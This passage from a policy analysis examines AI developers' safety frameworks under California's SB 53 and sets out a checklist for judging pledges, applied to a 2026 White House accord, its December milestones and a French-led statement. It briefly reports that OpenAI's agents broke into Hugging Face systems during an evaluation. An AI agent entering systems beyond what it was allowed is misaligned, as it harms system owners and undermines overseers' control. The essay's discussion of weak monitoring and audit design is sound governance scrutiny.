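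Anthropic had a defensible reason for keeping two documents. It said its voluntary policy would reflect best practice even where this went beyond the law. If every sentence in that policy had been enforceable, the company might have removed the ambitious ones, and readers would have learned less about its plans. The voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the compliance document. Anthropic could be liable if it falsely claimed in the voluntary policy to have a safeguard in place, but it would be much harder to hold the company liable for a sincere promise that it later withdrew.

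OpenAI narrowed a safeguard in its note on GPT-5.3-Codex, a few weeks after the law took effect. But the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026 to comply with the new laws is firmer than its older framework in one respect, because it has no competitor clause.

Google's case involves an old ambiguity. Gallagher reports that Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its earlier evaluations still applied, then added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects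 that Deep Think had been running on that model all along. The framework set no number for "material", so Google could at least argue that a score almost three times as high did not require new evaluations.

These cases do not establish a trend. They involve only three companies, and most of the details come from a group that campaigns against the companies' conduct. Anthropic also had reasons unrelated to SB 53 for rewriting its voluntary policy. A better test would count the measurable thresholds and hedged verbs in every framework from late 2025 and in its successor a year later. It would also check whether companies outside the law made similar changes.

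### Remedies

Reformers have suggested several changes, and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a convenient case to try them on.

The law could require a framework to name at least the test for each dangerous capability, the result that triggers action and the safeguard that must follow. OpenAI would then have had to include long-range autonomy in its framework, with a way to measure it, before relying on it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, considers SB 53's lack of detail a strength because AI changes too fast for lawmakers to choose good standards. Gallagher accepts that lawmakers should not write the technical rules and would give the job to an independent expert body under a government regulator, as the United States does with accounting standards. In the meantime, a legislature could require measurable thresholds without choosing the numbers, much as the European code does.

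Courts could also read ambiguity against the author. They already do this with some contracts, especially insurance policies, where the company writes the terms and the customer cannot negotiate them. If a framework had two reasonable readings, the stricter one would apply. OpenAI would then have needed the safeguards, since it had conceded that readers could take its framework to require them. OpenAI would have a weaker objection to being punished for breaking an unclear rule than if the state had written it, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have clarified it at any time. Used alone, the principle would encourage companies to delete unclear sentences altogether, so the law would also need to set minimum content for frameworks.

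An outside auditor could have asked OpenAI about the missing safeguards before the release and looked at the unpublished test results. But Gallagher warns that an audit is only as strict as the text it checks a company against. She expects Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because she thinks the company designed that document to be easy to satisfy.

The simplest change would be to require notice before amendment. A state could require 30 days' notice before a company weakens its framework, while letting companies strengthen theirs at once. If OpenAI had first announced its narrower reading on 5 February, the old text would have applied until 7 March, and any doubt about its meaning would have been left to a court. OpenAI could have waited, added the safeguards or released the model knowing that critics would hold it to the old text. A company could still weaken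 its framework, but employees, customers and the Attorney General could object while the stricter rule was in force.

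## Judging a pledge step by step: the White House accord of 2026

A reader can find most weak points in a safety pledge by going through it in a fixed order. A company can check its own draft the same way before signing.

1. List each promised act separately, working from the text itself rather than a summary. A promise to "test and secure" a model is two promises.
2. Mark the verb attached to each act. Besides hedged verbs such as "aim to", watch for "should", which only gives an opinion.
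3. Find the standard for each act, and who decides whether the company has met it.
4. List the exceptions and who may invoke them, including any that the company has built into a definition.
5. Look for a power to amend. It may cover the pledge itself or another document that gives the pledge its content.
6. Find the date, the evidence that outsiders will see, and what happens if the company fails.
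7. Describe the cheapest conduct that would still comply. Imagine a company that wants to spend as little as possible without breaking its word.

Many companies will do more than the minimum needed to keep the pledge, so that minimum is not a prediction of their conduct. But readers who expect more are taking the difference on trust.

### What the companies signed

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

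Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* sets out the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should have:

- "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems;
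- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all this, receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which makes five acts in all.

Some commentators described a stronger pledge than the one in the accord. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, wrote that the companies had committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also spoke of an evaluator inside each company. The accord only commits each company to "partner with" an outsider, who could work entirely from emailed documents. Both men may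 have been thinking of Amodei's and Altman's separate promises earlier that month.

### The verbs, standards and exceptions

The signers wrote that they "believe each company should" put the four layers in place. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies, calls the verbs "believe" and "should" unfalsifiable. A company cannot break a belief about what companies should do. According to the article, the signers use "will" only in their promise to hold meetings.

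But the signers also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). "This" refers to the controls and audits, so the companies promised them. A company that signs a document called a joint commitment should expect readers to take "are committed to" as a promise, even though the phrase can also describe an attitude, as in "we are committed to excellence".

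The accord's standards are weaker than its verbs. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI policy specialist cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, notes that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or offer a way to measure them. The phrase "as intended" may be an even bigger weakness, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs its monitoring system to sample one in every hundred of its AI agents' sessions and review them a week later. If the system does that, the auditor can approve it as working as intended without asking whether it would catch a break-in.

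The accord contains no if-then commitment, so a company could have all four layers and still release any model it liked. The accord therefore hardly needs an escape clause, effort clause or competitor clause. It appears to have none, which makes it look stricter than most of the companies' own frameworks. The signers want companies to resolve problems "promptly", but none of them promised to hold a model back in the meantime. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the text does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

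Antitrust law may create another exception. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies' lawyers are therefore most likely to worry about these meetings, which are the only thing the companies said they "will" do.

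The accord also has no clause allowing amendments. The companies do not need one, because they set the standards at their own meetings and can change what counts as "robust" without amending the text they signed.

### Dates, evidence and the cheapest way to comply

In September the accord had no deadlines, no penalties and no agency to supervise it. The companies do not have to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to rely on the companies' own account of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mehta thinks the main means of enforcement is the FTC's power over deceptive practices, though that power is of limited use against a pledge this vague. The FTC's chairman helps lead the administration's AI task force, so to enforce the pledge he would have to accuse companies of breaking an agreement that his own president had signed with them.

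| Promised act | What the company decides | Cheapest conduct that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | What is "robust" | Keep its existing monitoring and call it robust |
| Internal team | How many people, and with what powers | Ask a few current employees to confirm that the monitoring runs as designed |
| External auditor | Who it is, what it may see and how often it reports | Pay a friendly firm for one review and keep the result private |
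| Board committee | Who counts as "independent", and how often it meets | Give the job to an existing committee of outside directors |
| Regular meetings | What "regularly" means, and which standards to adopt | Meet once a year and agree on general principles |

Some of the companies may have been close to complying when they signed. Crowell & Moring note that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. Setting up the auditor and the board committee would probably take more new work, though a company could do both cheaply.

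It also helps to test a pledge against something that has already gone wrong, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which was part of the reason the companies made the accord. Had the accord existed then, OpenAI might not have breached it. The companies promised controls "to ensure" that models do not hack in unintended ways. A critic could read this as a guarantee, but OpenAI could say that it only describes the purpose of the controls, and that it had controls which failed. The companies also promised to monitor models during "training and deployment", but the evaluation that led to the break-in was arguably neither.

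### The December milestones

On 3 December, officials met the six companies and set dates for parts of the accord. The table uses the wording of the White House statement, as reported by Reuters (2026).

| Milestone | Verb | Deadline | Cheapest conduct that complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent board committee meets to review compliance | "will aim to" | 31 January 2027 | Try to arrange a meeting |
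| The company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor | agreed to | 31 December 2026 | Appoint the team and sign a contract with an auditor who starts later |
| The company announces a process for putting internal controls in place | agreed to | 31 December 2026 | Publish a short plan |
| The company has minimum internal standards for its controls | "committed to" | 31 January 2027 | Approve a one-page internal document |

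By verb alone, "committed to" is the strongest promise and "will aim to" the weakest. "Agreed to" is in between and may be Reuters' own phrase, since it is outside the quotation marks. Considering the standards and evidence behind each promise changes the ranking. The promise to hire an auditor is the easiest to check, because a company either has a contract with one by the end of the year or does not. The promise of minimum standards has the strongest verb but very little content, because each company could apparently write its own minimum and keep it private.

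The pledge's weakest verb applies to a board committee meeting, which companies can normally arrange, and the committee had more than eight weeks to meet. The hedge may be innocent, since executives cannot always speak for independent directors, and a company without a suitable committee would first have to appoint one. But the companies could have dealt with this by promising a meeting "by 31 January, or within 30 days of appointing the committee".

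Some of the December wording is weaker than the September text. A promise to have robust controls became a promise to announce a process for having them, together with standards that are only "minimum". The September controls were meant to stop models from entering systems in "unintended" ways, but in December "unintended" became "unexpected". After the summer's break-ins, a developer might well expect its agents to attempt more. Probably nobody meant to change the promise, but a company that wanted to narrow it could argue that it doesn't cover break-ins the company expected.

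One change has the opposite effect from the others. In September, the auditor's job was to assess whether the controls worked as intended. In December, it was to "monitor model safety". An auditor who took this literally could look beyond the company's design and ask whether the model was dangerous. However, the standards are due a month after the auditor, so in January the auditor may have nothing to measure a company against. The board committee could also meet before the standards exist.

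All of this wording comes from the White House, so a company that missed a deadline could say officials had described its promise loosely. Each company could prevent that argument by publishing the deadlines under its own name. The earliest deadline is December 31, 2026. No company is known to have named its auditor under the accord since the December meeting.

### The French-led statement

In November 2026, governments and AI companies endorsed a non-binding statement led by France. Global News lists Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain among the governments, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere among the companies. The statement covers a common approach to managing risk, the responsibilities of everyone involved in AI, and sharing information about serious incidents.

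The accord's most specific promise concerns a public repository of information from AI risk assessments, in a standard format that would let readers compare models. According to Global News, the signatories would "work to develop" the repository. This is an effort clause, so a company could comply by sending someone to a few meetings about the format. The repository would contain only non-sensitive information, and the companies would presumably have a large say in what is sensitive. Global News mentions no deadline or penalty.

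The signatories also promised the repository jointly, so if it never appears, each can blame the others. A company that fails to hire an auditor under the White House accord can't do that. However, the French-led statement would give outsiders something to read, whereas the American accord could produce four layers of oversight in each company without the public seeing any results. The two would work better together if the companies that signed both put their auditors' findings in the repository.

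Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the statement's contents, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

### What defenders and critics say

Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" because the leaders of the major American AI companies had all committed to it. This is an advantage because companies whose rivals make the same promise don't lose customers by paying for an audit, and they have little reason to ask for a competitor clause. However, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which weakens the argument.

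The accord is also quick. If the companies meet the December deadline, all six will have auditors three months after signing, when a bill introduced on the day they signed might still be in committee. According to the National Law Review, banks and public companies already combine internal controls, independent testing and board oversight, and a duty to have effective controls may stay useful longer than detailed rules on how to build a model. Lawmakers could later make the arrangement compulsory and add rules on who may be an auditor. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions open.

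Critics reply that the companies still control their own oversight. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that they are free to define its scope and scale. Adjei, in *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters*, objects that the companies choose their own auditors, that their own boards review the findings, and that nothing happens if they fall short. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, summarised the accord as an agreement "not to be regulated".

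Marcus may be right about the effect on legislation. The signers say only that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time, and Trump believes the companies can monitor themselves without more regulation. One precedent is the White House commitments of 2023, which several of the same companies signed and kept unevenly. Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew pledges would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. Trump later cancelled the order, so the 2023 commitments did not lead to lasting federal rules.

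The critics are right that the accord has no penalty and no independent enforcer, but adding them would change little by itself. Even a regulator that could impose huge fines would rarely have grounds to, because a company can comply by doing almost nothing. For enforcement to matter much, the companies would first have to promise something they could visibly fail to do.

### One clause rewritten

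The clause on auditors is the best one to start with, because an auditor can supply evidence about the other layers. A company could replace it with this:

> From 1 March 2027, we will not release a new frontier model, or run one in a hacking test, until an outside auditor reports that our controls can stop it from entering computer systems without permission. Before the first check, we will publish the auditor's name, fees and methods. We will publish every result within seven days, including failures, but the auditor may withhold details that would help an attacker. We may release an update without this check only if it repairs a flaw that is already causing harm and the auditor agrees that waiting would be more dangerous. We will announce this within three days and withdraw the update if it has not passed the check within 30 days. We will give 60 days' notice before weakening this clause.

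The exception is fair because a rule that delayed an urgent repair could hurt the people it was meant to protect. It is also narrow, since the auditor must agree and the permission expires. The clause covers hacking tests as well as releases because of what happened at Hugging Face.

The company could still comply most easily by hiring a lenient auditor who uses an easy test, but outside experts would see the method and could say publicly that it was too easy. They could not do this under the accord, because it lets the company keep the method and the result private.

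A company that signed this clause would give up some control over its release dates. If each check took two weeks, every model could arrive up to two weeks later, about as long as the training pause that OpenAI chose in August. A failed check could delay a model for much longer, and the company would have to wait even if a rival released a similar model. It would also have to disclose failures that it can currently keep private, which might drive away customers or lower its share price. In a lawsuit, it could no longer argue that its promise was too vague to break.

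It could still choose its auditor, design its own controls and keep security flaws secret. It could also withdraw from the clause with 60 days' notice, so at any given time the clause would bind it for about the next two months.
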